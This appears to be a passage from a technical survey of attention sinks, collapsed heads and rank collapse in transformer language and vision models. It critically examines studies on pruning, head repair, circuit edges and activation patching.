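A finished model can have many low-entropy heads without having gone through such a failure. Varre and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of one attention head, gradient descent pushes softmax weights towards a single position even when more even weights would fit equally well. This happens slowly, because their upper bound on the other positions' relative weights falls only with the logarithm of training time. They also note that researchers disagree about whether low entropy is harmful.

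Zhai and colleagues distinguish entropy collapse from rank collapse. They say that under entropy collapse, the attention matrix keeps a high rank and gradients grow instead of vanishing. The claim about rank fits the previous-token head in the example above but not the sink head, whose attention matrix has zero entropy and a rank of 1.

### Attention maps that repeat across layers

Two years earlier, Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepViT*, had used "attention collapse" for something else. They trained Vision Transformers of increasing depth and found that accuracy stopped improving after 24 blocks. In the deeper models, later layers had nearly the same attention maps as their neighbours. For head $h$ and token $t$, they compared layers $p$ and $q$ with a cosine similarity:

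$$M_{h,t}^{p,q} = \frac{A_{h,:,t}^{p} \cdot A_{h,:,t}^{q}}{\lVert A_{h,:,t}^{p}\rVert\,\lVert A_{h,:,t}^{q}\rVert}$$

Here $A_{h,:,t}$ lists the attention that token $t$ receives from every query. In a model with 32 blocks, over 90% of these lists counted as similar after block 17. That figure is the share of comparisons that passed a threshold, not the cosine similarity. *MaiT* (2022) reports the similarity itself, which averaged 0.75 across the last eight layers of a 36-layer image model and fell to 0.65 when some heads could attend only within a mask.

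A high score doesn't show which pattern is repeated. Two layers of previous-token heads would score close to 1, as would two layers of uniform heads. The formula can also miss similar heads, because it compares only heads with the same index, and the order of heads within a layer is usually arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues found that under 30% of the maps within a single block were similar, so the heads hadn't become copies of each other.

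Zhou and colleagues argue that the repetition causes the plateau in accuracy. Widening the token vectors of a 12-block model from 256 to 768 dimensions reduced the repetition and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 79.3%. But it also increased the parameter count from 8 million to 86 million, which could explain the gain by itself. Their better evidence comes from a small change that recombines the maps of a layer's heads with learned weights. This change adds very little computation and improved the accuracy of the 32-block model by 1.6%.

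### Deep layers with nearly rank-one maps

Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, measured single attention matrices in language models. If the matrix for $T$ tokens has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_T$, its approximate rank is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; 0.90\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_T^2\big)$$

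A value of 1 means that the rows of attention weights are nearly multiples of one another, and since each row sums to one, all the queries attend in nearly the same way. Using 100 passages of 100 tokens each, Sanyal and colleagues found this in every head of 22 of the last 24 layers of GPT-2 XL. They call such layers lazy. Llama-3-8B may have no entirely lazy layer, but about 500 of its 1,024 heads were close to rank one.

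The paper's main text interprets the result as near-uniform averaging over the sequence, but its appendix contradicts this. In a lazy layer of GPT-2 XL, almost all the attention goes to the first token, and a second measurement shows that many of the degenerate matrices have most of their mass in one column.

The arithmetic supports the appendix. In a causal head with uniform attention, row $i$ has $i$ weights of $1/i$, whose squares add up to $1/i$. Over 100 rows, these sums total 5.19. Hardy's inequality implies that the largest squared singular value is below 4, or 77% of the total, so the approximate rank is at least 2. A head that always attends to the first token has a rank of exactly 1. Most of these degenerate heads are probably sink heads.

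Sanyal and colleagues say their heads differ from ordinary sink heads because the remaining attention is spread almost evenly, with no meaningful structure. The approximate rank can't establish this. Suppose a head attends fully to the first token at 91 of 100 queries and to a different token at each of the other nine. The squared singular values are 91 and nine ones, so the first accounts for 91% of the total and the approximate rank is 1. An induction head that finds nine matches in a passage would therefore count as degenerate. Removing the first column and rescaling the rest, as Vig and Belinkov did for entropy, would show the nine matches.

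Sanyal and colleagues also tested whether lazy layers contain anything worth reusing. They took groups of four layers from a trained 12-layer GPT-2 small and used each group to initialise a new four-layer model. The last four layers, with an average rank of 1.22, were no better a starting point than random weights, while layers with higher ranks did better. The test moved those last layers from the end of the network to directly after the embeddings, where their inputs are very different, so it doesn't show that they were useless in their original place.

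*Analyzing the Mechanism of Attention Collapse in VGGT from a Dynamics Perspective* (2025) shows how the word "uniform" can mislead. In the deep layers of VGGT, a vision model for reconstructing 3D scenes, all tokens attend to nearly the same areas. The paper calls these attention maps almost uniform but also states that their entropy shrinks. Both can be true only if "uniform" means that the rows of a map are similar to each other, because rows that spread attention evenly would have maximal entropy.

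### Rank collapse and representational collapse

Attention collapse can also mean rank collapse, in which all the tokens' hidden states approach their average. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) showed that attention without residual connections or MLPs loses rank doubly exponentially with depth.

The uniform head in the four-token example shows why repeated mixing has this effect. If its output replaces the hidden state at every layer, the second token's value moves halfway towards the first token's 0.1 with each layer, from 2 to 1.05 and then to 0.575. The later tokens also converge towards 0.1, so all four eventually become nearly equal. Residual connections work against this by carrying each token's own state forward.

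Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, express both kinds of collapse as conditions on the final layer's hidden states. Let $V^{(L)}$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the states $v_1^{(L)}, \dots, v_n^{(L)}$. Rank collapse to within $\Delta$ means that

$$\left\lVert V^{(L)} - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top V^{(L)} \right\rVert_F < \Delta$$

In the second term, every row is replaced with the average row. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The name is imprecise because the rows can be very close to their average while the matrix still has full rank.

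Representational collapse means that

$$\left\lVert v_n^{(L)} - v_{n-1}^{(L)} \right\rVert_2 < \Delta$$

for a sequence whose last two tokens are the same, as the text before them grows.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, originally compared the final state of a sequence with the final state of the same sequence with its last token repeated. The two definitions are equivalent because, under the causal mask, adding a token at the end leaves all earlier states unchanged. They proved that the difference between the two final states approaches zero as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. In a long sequence, one more copy of a token barely changes any weighted average.

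Computers store hidden states with limited precision, so at some length the two states become identical and the model has to give both sequences the same answer. For example, it may be unable to distinguish 1,000 ones from 1,001. In a related copying test, Google's Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a string of ones followed by a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the string had about 300 ones. A hint that the digit might not be a one helped considerably, which suggests that the model still retained some information about the zero.

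Rank collapse implies representational collapse, with a factor of two in the threshold. Suppose the first norm is below $\Delta/2$. That norm pools the deviations of all the rows, so no single row can be more than $\Delta/2$ from the average row $\bar v$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert v_n - v_{n-1}\rVert \le \lVert v_n - \bar v\rVert + \lVert v_{n-1} - \bar v\rVert < \tfrac{\Delta}{2} + \tfrac{\Delta}{2} = \Delta$$

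The reverse is not true because the second condition restricts only two rows. If four tokens have final values 0, 10, 5 and 5, the last two are identical, so representational collapse is complete. But the average is 5 and the first two tokens are each 5 away from it, so the first norm is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1.

The two conditions also have different causes. Barbero and colleagues associate rank collapse with depth and representational collapse with context length. They add that complete rank collapse occurs only in linear systems, while representational collapse can also occur in ordinary transformers.

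They measured the first norm in Google's Gemma 7B on addition problems of increasing length. The hidden states were more spread out with the BOS token than without it, which they cite as support for their view that sinks prevent excessive mixing. The norm sums deviations over all tokens, so it tends to grow with prompt length even if the typical deviation stays the same, and only comparisons at equal length are informative.

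### Collapsed heads in BLOOM

Schallon's study examines heads that concentrate their attention on the first position in four sizes of BLOOM, a family of openly available multilingual models. It sorts the heads by BOS mass averaged over all queries. A head with a BOS mass of 0.50 or less counts as healthy, one between 0.50 and 0.95 as a "BOS-sink" head, and one above 0.95 as dead. A head that attends uniformly would fall below 0.50 on any prompt of five tokens or more, and so would count as healthy.

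| Parameters | Heads per layer | Where collapse concentrates | Collapsed heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 16 | Heads 9 to 15 | 44% |
| 1.7 billion | 16 | Heads 9 to 15 | 36% |
| 3 billion | 32 | Heads 20 to 30 | 38% |
| 7.1 billion | 32 | Heads 21 to 30 | 31% |

Of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 384 heads, 242 were healthy, 136 were BOS-sink heads, 3 were dead, and 3 had unusually low entropy without attending mainly to the first token.

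Schallon reports a two-peaked distribution of BOS mass, with most heads near 0 or above 0.8 and few in between, and concludes that a threshold of 0.40 or 0.60 would give nearly the same classification. This may hold for the model as a whole, but not for every group of heads. In the 18 layers that Schallon later retrained, the BOS mass of head 5 ranged from 0.166 to 0.666. Four of these 18 heads counted as collapsed, and three of the four would have counted as healthy at a threshold of 0.60.

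The diagnosis relies on one prompt. Schallon, an independent researcher and the study's only author, says the results are stable across prompts but gives no figures for others. A single prompt is a weak basis for calling a head dead, because the idealised induction head described earlier also attends to the first token until something repeats. Schallon calls the dead heads "functionally inert" based on their attention weights alone, without ablating them.

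### Which heads can reach the first token

BLOOM uses ALiBi, a method that tells the model about word order by penalising attention to distant tokens. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced it. For the query at position $i$, the attention weights are

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(q_i K^\top + m\cdot[-(i-1), \dots, -2, -1, 0]\big)$$

The slope $m$ is a fixed number that differs between heads. The penalty is zero at the query's own position and always largest at the first position.

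Schallon attributes the collapse to this penalty, claiming that it concentrates in the heads with the steepest slopes. With heads numbered from zero, the study gives the slope of head $h$ in a layer of $H$ heads as

$$m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

This number gets *smaller* as $h$ increases. In a model with 16 heads per layer, the slope is 0.7071 for head 0 and 0.0039 for head 15. The study calls the latter the steepest, but its own list of slopes shows that it is the gentlest. The penalty multiplies the first token's weight, before normalisation, by these factors:

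| Head | Slope | First token 10 positions back | First token 100 positions back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7071 | 0.0008 | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 4 | 0.1768 | 0.17 | 0.00000002 |
| 8 | 0.0442 | 0.64 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.0110 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The heads that collapse are those whose distance penalty is small enough to let them attend to the first position. Head 0 could hardly become a sink head on a long prompt, because its query-key score would have to overcome a penalty of 70.7 at a distance of 100 tokens. If all its scores were equal before the penalty, it would give about half its attention to the current token and a quarter to the one before. Its low attention to BOS follows from its slope and is not evidence that the head does useful work.

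The study also states that the first position has a penalty of zero. This mistake may come from the Hugging Face code for BLOOM, which adds $m$ times each key's position instead of subtracting $m$ times its distance. This gives the first position a bias of zero and every later position a positive bias. Adding a constant to all the scores in a row does not change the softmax, so both versions give the same weights and put the first position at a disadvantage.

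Reach can't be the whole explanation, because the affected band in the two larger models ends at head 30, although head 31 has the gentlest slope and therefore the longest reach. The data also don't show that ALiBi causes sinks, since sinks form in models without it. On this evidence, the slopes influence which heads can use the first token as a sink.

### Repairing the heads

Schallon then tried to repair the collapsed heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The procedure gives them new random query, key and value weights and sets their output weights to zero, so that at first they add nothing to the residual stream. It then trains only these heads. A first pass retrained 108 heads and raised the number of healthy heads from 242 to 341. A second pass retrained another 39 and raised the number to 379, or 98.7% of the model's heads. Training the collapsed heads for 15 epochs without resetting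 them revived none.

The perplexity results are mixed. On text like the curated collection used for training, perplexity fell from 16.99 to 15.10. A second version, trained on ordinary web text from the C4 collection, had only the first pass. The table compares both versions with the original on other text, where lower is again better.

| Model | 12 held-out prompts | 50 C4 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.45 | 32.42 |
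| Repaired with curated text | 28.76 | 74.11 |
| Repaired with C4 text | 29.59 | 29.30 |

Each repaired model improved on the kind of text it had trained on and got worse on other kinds. Schallon interprets this as specialisation. But the C4 model was trained and tested on different texts from the same split of C4, and the study did not train a comparison model on the same text for as long without a reset. Additional training on C4 could therefore explain the improvement from 32.42 to 29.30.

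The count of healthy heads is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a head that attends almost uniformly has a low BOS mass and passes the test whether or not it has learned anything useful. In another experiment, Schallon reset all 18 instances of head 5 along with the main group, including 14 that were already healthy. The reported BOS masses fell to between 0.02 and 0.08, and training perplexity briefly reached 12.70, 25% below the original, before rising again within the first epoch. That result comes from one run, and Schallon says in one place that the perplexity was measured on training text and in another that it was measured on the evaluation prompts.

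The repair also affected heads that it hadn't directly modified. Among roughly 200 heads outside the main group, 76 had their BOS mass change by more than 0.05 after the first pass, and two healthy heads in the last layer became BOS-sink heads. An experimenter could test whether the repaired heads contribute anything by disabling them again and measuring the loss on new text, but Schallon doesn't report this test.

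## Whether a head that attends to the sink is idle

Labels such as Schallon's "functionally inert" rest on the no-op argument, which has four steps:

1. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to retrieve still has to put its attention somewhere.
2. It puts that attention on the sink, where the value vector is small.
3. The head's output is therefore close to zero.
4. So the head does nothing on this input.

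The first step follows from the softmax formula and always holds. The other three depend on the head and the text.

### From attention weight to output

Gu and colleagues found small value vectors at the first position in four model families, which supports the second step in general. Each head has its own value matrix, though, so the claim needs checking for the head in question. If every prompt starts with the same BOS token, a head computes the same value vector from that token every time, so one measurement per head is enough.

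The third step fails more often because it leaves out the attention that does not go to the sink. If the value at the sink has length 0.05 and every other value has length 1, a fully active head could write an output of length 1.

| Weight on the sink | Contribution from the sink | Largest possible contribution from other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.05 |
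| 0.99 | 0.050 | 0.01 |

A head is commonly called a "sink head" if it puts at least 30% of its attention on the sink, but at that threshold it can still write 70% as much as a fully active head. Even when 95% of the attention is on the sink, the other 5% can contribute as much to the output as the sink does. The output is reliably close to zero only when nearly all the attention is on the sink and the sink's value vector is small. Small outputs can also add up. If 100 heads each wrote a vector of length 0.05 in the same direction, the total would have length 5.

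The fourth step generalizes from one output to the whole input. A head computes a separate output at every position, so it can be idle at one token and retrieve information at the next. A near-zero output can also matter to a later component that responds when the head is active, because it indicates that the head found nothing.

### Heads with two modes

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. They ran the model on the text "Hello! I've been well. I hope that you're doing well." The tokenizer splits "I've" into "I", an apostrophe and "ve", and likewise separates the "re" in "you're". The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, as it is at "ve" and "re". Otherwise it attends to BOS.

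The head's value vector was shortest at BOS and longest at the apostrophe, so the head writes little when it attends to BOS by default and a lot when it attends to the token it responds to. Because the head is in the first layer, its value vector at each token depends only on that token's identity, so these lengths would be the same in any other sentence.

The example shows how much a head's label can depend on the text. The sentence has 18 tokens including BOS, and the head fires at two of them. If it attended entirely to BOS everywhere else, its BOS mass would be 16/18, or 0.89, which would make it a "BOS-sink" head in Schallon's classification. In a sentence without apostrophes, its BOS mass would be 1, and it would count as dead.

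*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B whose activity depends on the kind of text. The paper calls it head 25 in one place and head 26 in another. The head attends to the sink on samples from Wikipedia, which the paper calls being dormant, but it has varied attention patterns on samples from GitHub, which are mostly code, and counts as active there. The paper treats a sink together with unusually small values at the sink token as the sign of a dormant head. The sink and the small values form at the same time during training, which the paper cites as evidence that they reinforce each other.

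Induction heads also have an idle mode and an active mode. A head can therefore be idle on one prompt and necessary on another, and a test on a narrow set of texts can easily miss its active mode. If the pattern a head responds to occurs in 1% of texts, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing no example.

Barbero and colleagues add that this on–off behaviour may hold only for texts like those seen in training. As the context grows, the softmax divides its weight among more positions, so sharp attention eventually disperses.

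### Over-mixing

The no-op argument explains why a head with nothing to retrieve attends to the sink, but not why models have so many of these heads. Barbero and colleagues propose that idle heads keep the model from mixing its tokens too much, which would eventually make the tokens' hidden states hard to tell apart (the rank and representational collapse of the previous section). On this view, keeping a head idle is useful even though the head may contribute nothing to the output.

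Their theoretical argument limits how much a small change to one token can affect another. Let $h_s^{(0)}$ be the initial state at position $s$ and $h_t^{(L)}$ the state at position $t$ after $L$ layers. For each layer, they add up the attention weights of all $H$ heads and include a term for the residual connection:

$$\bar A^{(\ell)}_{t,s} = \sum_{h} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,s} + \frac{1}{H}\,\mathbf{1}[t=s]$$

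The bound is then

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t^{(L)}}{\partial h_s^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar A^{(1)}_{k_1,s}\,\bar A^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\cdots \bar A^{(L)}_{t,k_{L-1}}$$

Here $C$ limits how strongly any one layer can amplify a change. The sum runs over every route from $s$ to $t$, with one position per layer.

In a model with two layers of one head each and a three-token prompt starting with BOS, a change in the second token can reach the third by two routes, moving in either the first layer or the second. No route runs through BOS, because BOS can't attend to the second token. If attention is uniform, the sum over the two routes is $\tfrac13\left(\tfrac32+\tfrac43\right) = 0.94$. If the second and third tokens instead give 90% of their attention to BOS and split the rest evenly among the other positions they can attend to, the sum is $0.05\,(1.1+1.05)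 = 0.11$.

The over-mixing account does not require the value at BOS to be small. A large value would add the same vector in every prompt and still carry no information from one token to another. Small values are compatible with both this account and the no-op argument, but only the no-op argument requires them.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that the model's actual sensitivity fell. The proof also treats queries and keys as independent of the values, so it leaves out changes in the attention weights. These changes can be the largest effect for a head with two modes. For example, changing an ordinary token to an apostrophe makes the Gemma head switch its attention from BOS to that token.

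Barbero and colleagues also tested the idea on Gemma 7B. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, keeping the number of tokens the same, and measured how far every token's hidden state moved in each layer. The change spread much further when they left out the BOS token. In a separate comparison of four heads, attention maps became smoother without BOS.

Both results fit the theory, but the perturbation test changes only one word in one paragraph. Gemma was also trained with BOS, so omitting that token may make the model work badly in general as well as removing the sink, and a general malfunction could also spread the change.

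Smaller models that they trained from scratch, with about 120 million parameters, give some evidence that models don't strictly need many sinks. Three of these used a mask that let tokens attend only within their own document. One trained without BOS, one had a BOS token before each document, and one could always attend to a BOS token fixed at the start of the sequence. Their sink rates were 28%, 83% and 91%, but all three had a validation loss of 2.67. At this size, a model can evidently do equally well with far fewer heads attending to the first position. The sink rate covers only that position, so the first model may also have used sinks elsewhere.

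### A proof that some tasks require a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model needs a sink to perform a task similar to the apostrophe head's. The input is a sequence of at least four vectors. The first is BOS, one of the others is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Three coordinates of each vector mark its type, and at least two more hold its content. The content is zero for BOS and is drawn independently for the other vectors from a continuous distribution with bounded density.

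The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of all the vectors so far, including the trigger but not BOS. The loss is the largest error at any position on any possible input, which is a much stricter standard than average error.

The first theorem covers one softmax attention layer with a single head. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a loss $\eta$ low enough that every model with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies

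$$A_{i,1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs.

The main idea of the proof is visible in short sequences. Let $V$ be the head's value and output matrices combined, and let $b$ be the BOS vector.

1. The first position can attend only to BOS and must output zero, so $Vb$ must be close to zero.
2. If an ordinary token $z$ comes next and receives weight $a$ from itself, the output there is $(1-a)Vb + aVz$. This must also be close to zero, so either $a$ or $Vz$ is small.
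3. $Vz$ can't be small for many different tokens $z$. If the trigger came next, the model would have to include $z$ in an average, and a matrix that had erased $z$ couldn't do so.
4. So $a$ must be small, and almost all the weight goes to BOS.

Ran-Milo extends this reasoning to longer sequences. A second theorem covers models with several softmax layers, but its conclusion is weaker. On nearly all inputs whose trigger is at the third position or later, at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position after BOS.

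A third theorem covers ReLU attention, whose weights, unlike softmax's, don't have to sum to one. A ReLU attention layer can perform the task with zero error and no attention to BOS, because it can set all its weights to zero when there is no trigger. This suggests that softmax's normalisation causes the sink, at least for this task.

The models in the theorems have no MLPs or residual connections. With several layers, such a model differs greatly from a real transformer, because each layer's output replaces the hidden states instead of adding to them. The theorems also don't cover layers with several heads, where one head could cancel another's unwanted output. They don't give a formula for $\eta$ either, so one can't use them to calculate the minimum sink strength for a model with a given loss.

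In experiments with 16-token sequences, single-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on BOS at non-trigger positions, while ReLU models put almost none there. Ran-Milo also trained deeper models with several heads per layer and residual connections. In a model with four layers of four heads each, most heads developed sinks, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. This fits the second theorem, which requires a sink somewhere in the model but not in every head.

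The proof also shows that a head can attend to the sink at some positions and do important work at others. The task requires a sink because the head must write nothing at some positions and transmit information at others. If the head never had to write anything, its value matrix could be zero, and it wouldn't matter where it attended. The proof doesn't establish that every sink head in a trained model does important work.

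### Whether the sink's value carries information

Another proposal is that heads attend to the sink to read something from it. *BOS Summary* proposes that the first token describes the whole input, but this can't be literally true of a BOS token at the first position in a causal model, because information from later tokens can't reach it.

The amount of attention that BOS receives can still convey something. If a head gives it a weight of $A_{t,1}$ at position $t$, the sink's contribution to the residual stream is

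$$A_{t,1}\, W_O v_1$$

where $v_1$ is the fixed value at BOS. The direction is always the same, and only the length varies. A later component could use this length as a signal, for instance that the head has found no match. That is one number per head and position, much less than a summary of the text.

The fixed value may also be useful if later components depend on it. If zeroing a sink head hurts the model's performance but replacing its output with the average does not, the head supplies a constant that the model relies on.

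Other sinks can carry more information. Without a BOS token, the first position holds an ordinary word, and its value can at least identify that word. Sinks later in the text, such as those Wong and colleagues found in reasoning models, can attend to everything before them and could in principle summarise it.

### Removing the token, the heads or their edges

Experimenters have tested the importance of sinks with three interventions. Removing the BOS token takes the resting position away from every head at once. Removing sink heads leaves the token in place for the remaining heads. Removing edges cuts the connections between particular heads and other components, often within a circuit that the experimenter has already isolated from the rest of the model.

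Barbero and colleagues trained a model with BOS fixed at the first position. When they then omitted BOS, the sink rate fell from 90.84% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. Another model was trained with BOS before each document, but not always at the start of the sequence. Omitting BOS there lowered the sink rate from 83% to 50% and raised the loss by only 0.01. The damage in the first model thus comes from its reliance on BOS, and it doesn't show that any individual sink head is necessary.

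Removing the heads harms the model much less. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by BOS mass on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. They excluded the first and last layers and set the output weights of the highest-ranked heads to zero, without adjusting the rest of the model. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

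| Model | Share pruned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 | 0.641 | 10.21 | 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 | 0.643 | 17.31 | 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 | 0.694 | 10.18 | 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 | 0.631 | 7.71 | 20.55 |

At 12.5%, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. At 25%, the Llama model loses 4.2 points on average but 12.9 on MMLU, the test used for the ranking, where it falls from 0.653 to 0.524. The model's perplexity also more than doubles.

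How expendable the heads look therefore depends on the metric. Sok and colleagues compared their method with Wanda-SP, which ranks components by their weights and activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda-SP gave a lower average accuracy (0.572) than pruning sink heads, but also a much lower perplexity (10.75). Pruning sink heads thus preserved more of the model's ability to choose among given answers and less of its ability to predict ordinary text. Neither comparison shows whether removing sink heads does less damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads, which would be the more direct test of whether they are idle.

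Sok and colleagues also switched off heads one at a time. Removing a head with high BOS mass had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, while removing one with low BOS mass had more varied effects and sometimes clearly lowered it. But redundancy can hide the effect of losing one head, as it did with the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. Sok and colleagues also make near-zero sensitivity to ablation part of their definition of a sink head, so a head that attends to BOS but is sensitive to ablation doesn't count as one. The useful finding is the correlation between BOS mass and the effect of ablation, which is clearest in the deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, some removals lowered accuracy even though BOS mass was high there.

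### The BOS-sink edges in copying circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues got a very different result when they removed what they call BOS-sink edges from the copying circuits in two Pythia models. For comparison, they removed the same number of random edges.

| Model | Full circuit | Without BOS-sink edges | Without random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 89.9% | 22.4% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.0% | 76.7% | 3.4% |

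The BOS-sink edges account for a loss of 67.5 points in the smaller model and 19.3 in the larger one, compared with 89.0 and 92.6 for random edges. They matter less than typical circuit edges, but they are not idle. This seems to conflict with a statement elsewhere in the paper that sink heads don't contribute to the copying computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the edges suppress competing attention signals, but this experiment doesn't test that explanation.

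The meaning of the result depends on which heads count as sink heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues label each head by its attention from the last position only, averaged over copying prompts. They measure three weights and divide each by its own threshold:

- attention to the previous token, with a threshold of 0.20
- attention to BOS, with a threshold of 0.30
- attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, with a threshold of 0.15

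A head counts as a BOS-sink head if its BOS score passes the threshold and is at least 1.5 times the next-highest score. A head without such a clear lead also counts if BOS has the highest score and the head's attention isn't too widely spread. By these rules, 57% of the heads in Pythia-160M and 63% in Pythia-410M are BOS-sink heads.

None of the three weights measures attention to the answer, which is the token *after* the earlier occurrence. Consider a head that gives 45% of its attention to BOS, 40% to the answer and very little to the other two positions. It is probably copying the answer, but it gets the BOS-sink label because its BOS score of 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 is far higher than its other two. If attention to the answer replaced the third weight, the third score would be 0.40/0.15 = 2.7, and the head would count as an induction head. This change relabels 13% of the 1,088 heads in the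 five Pythia models. Some of the edges removed as BOS-sink edges may therefore belong to heads that copy the answer.

The labels apply to heads, and the description of the experiment doesn't explain how they carry over to edges. A BOS-sink edge could be one that leaves a BOS-sink head, one that enters it, or either. The description also omits what replaced the values of the removed edges and how many edges were removed, so the loss per edge is unknown. If the replacement values came from the corrupted prompt, as in most of the study, removing an outgoing edge of a head that wrote the same constant in both prompts would have had no effect. In that case, at least some of the labelled heads must have been responding to the text.

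ACDC's selection of edges also limits the comparison with pruning. It had already discarded every edge whose removal made little difference, so the sink-head edges left in a circuit are the ones most likely to matter. Sink heads are underrepresented among the heads the circuits share. Everything outside the circuit also carried corrupted values, so the rest of the model couldn't compensate. Sok and colleagues, by contrast, removed heads from an otherwise intact model, where other heads could take over.

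Repeating the removal but keeping the heads that give more than 15% of their attention to the answer would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from mislabelled copying heads. If accuracy in Pythia-160M then stayed near 90%, those heads would explain the result. If it still fell sharply, heads that mostly attend to BOS would be helping with the copying in some other way.

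## How attention sinks change the result of a patching test

Patching the first position often has no effect at all, whether or not the model depends on the sink there. The causal mask lets that position attend only to itself, so each head's output there depends only on the position's own state, and so does the MLP's. If $h_1^{(\ell)}$ is the first position's state before layer $\ell$, then

$$h_1^{(\ell+1)} = f_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}\big)$$

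and no later token enters the calculation. Two prompts that begin with the same token have the same $h_1^{(0)}$, so they also have the same $h_1^{(1)}$, and so on through the last layer. Every head therefore computes the same key and the same value at the first position in both runs.

### Replacing an activation with itself

If the activations at the first position are the same in both prompts, resample patching there has zero effect under both noising and denoising. Attribution patching also gives zero, because its score is proportional to the difference between the two activations. Position-wise mean ablation has zero effect too if every prompt in the reference dataset starts with the same token as these two, because the average of identical vectors is the same vector. Ablating with a mean over all positions is different, because it would replace the first position's activation with something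 close to an ordinary token's.

The argument applies to every position before the prompts first differ. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested attribution patching on a version of the name task. The clean prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley". Both begin with a BOS token. The first 10 of their 15 tokens are the same, so patching any component at those positions has no effect, even though they include both candidate names. Patching a sink at a comma or line break in a shared opening would have no effect either.

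The result holds only for a causal model with the same position encoding in both runs. It doesn't apply to BERT, whose first token can attend to the whole text. It also fails if there is no BOS token and the prompts begin with different names. A patch at the first position then changes the name and may also change the sink, and their effects can't be separated using the score.

When both prompts start with the same token, path patching also misses the components that create the sink. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink to a positional signal that the first layer's MLP writes, and they found that disrupting any part of the mechanism weakens or removes the sink. Path patching would still give that MLP's contribution at the first position a score of exactly zero.

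### Interventions that reach the sink

To measure what the sink contributes, an experimenter has to either use a value at the first position that doesn't come from the other prompt, or change how later positions attend to the first. Either change also disturbs something besides the sink's contribution.

| Intervention | What it tests | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Set the first position's value to zero | The fixed vector that the head adds from the sink | Later components may rely on that constant |
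| Set the first position's key to zero | How strongly the sink holds attention | Other tokens receive the freed attention |
| Mask the first position for all later queries | The same, with the sink removed completely | Other tokens receive all of the freed attention |
| Insert the state of another position | Whether the state makes the position a sink | The key and value change together |
| Omit or change the first token | Whether the model depends on that token | Every head and layer, and possibly general performance |
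| Patch a later query | When the head moves attention away from the sink | Attention to all other tokens in the same row |

A position whose key is set to zero still receives attention. Its attention score, which is the scaled product of query and key before the softmax, becomes 0, and the softmax gives a score of 0 some weight. If the sink had a score of 5 and the only other token a score of 0, each would now receive half the attention. Masking removes the position from the softmax by setting its score to minus infinity. The mask must not apply to the first position's own query, which has nothing else to attend to.

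Zeroing the sink's value vector is the most selective of these tests because it leaves all the attention weights in that head unchanged. It tests the second step of the no-op argument, that the sink contributes little to the head's output, but doesn't show what would happen if that attention went to other tokens.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also transplanted the responsible signal to another position, which moved the sink there. This is stronger evidence than removal alone, because general damage to the model could weaken a sink but is unlikely to create one at a position the experimenter chose.

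### Live edges into and out of a sink head

Identical keys and values at the sink don't make a sink head's output identical in the two runs. Let $a$ be the attention weight on the sink and $m$ the weighted average of the values at all other positions, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Before the output matrix, the head computes

$$o = a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,m$$

The sink's value $v_1$ is the same in both runs, but $a$ and $m$ can differ. The query at the current position affects $a$, and that query depends on text that differs between the prompts.

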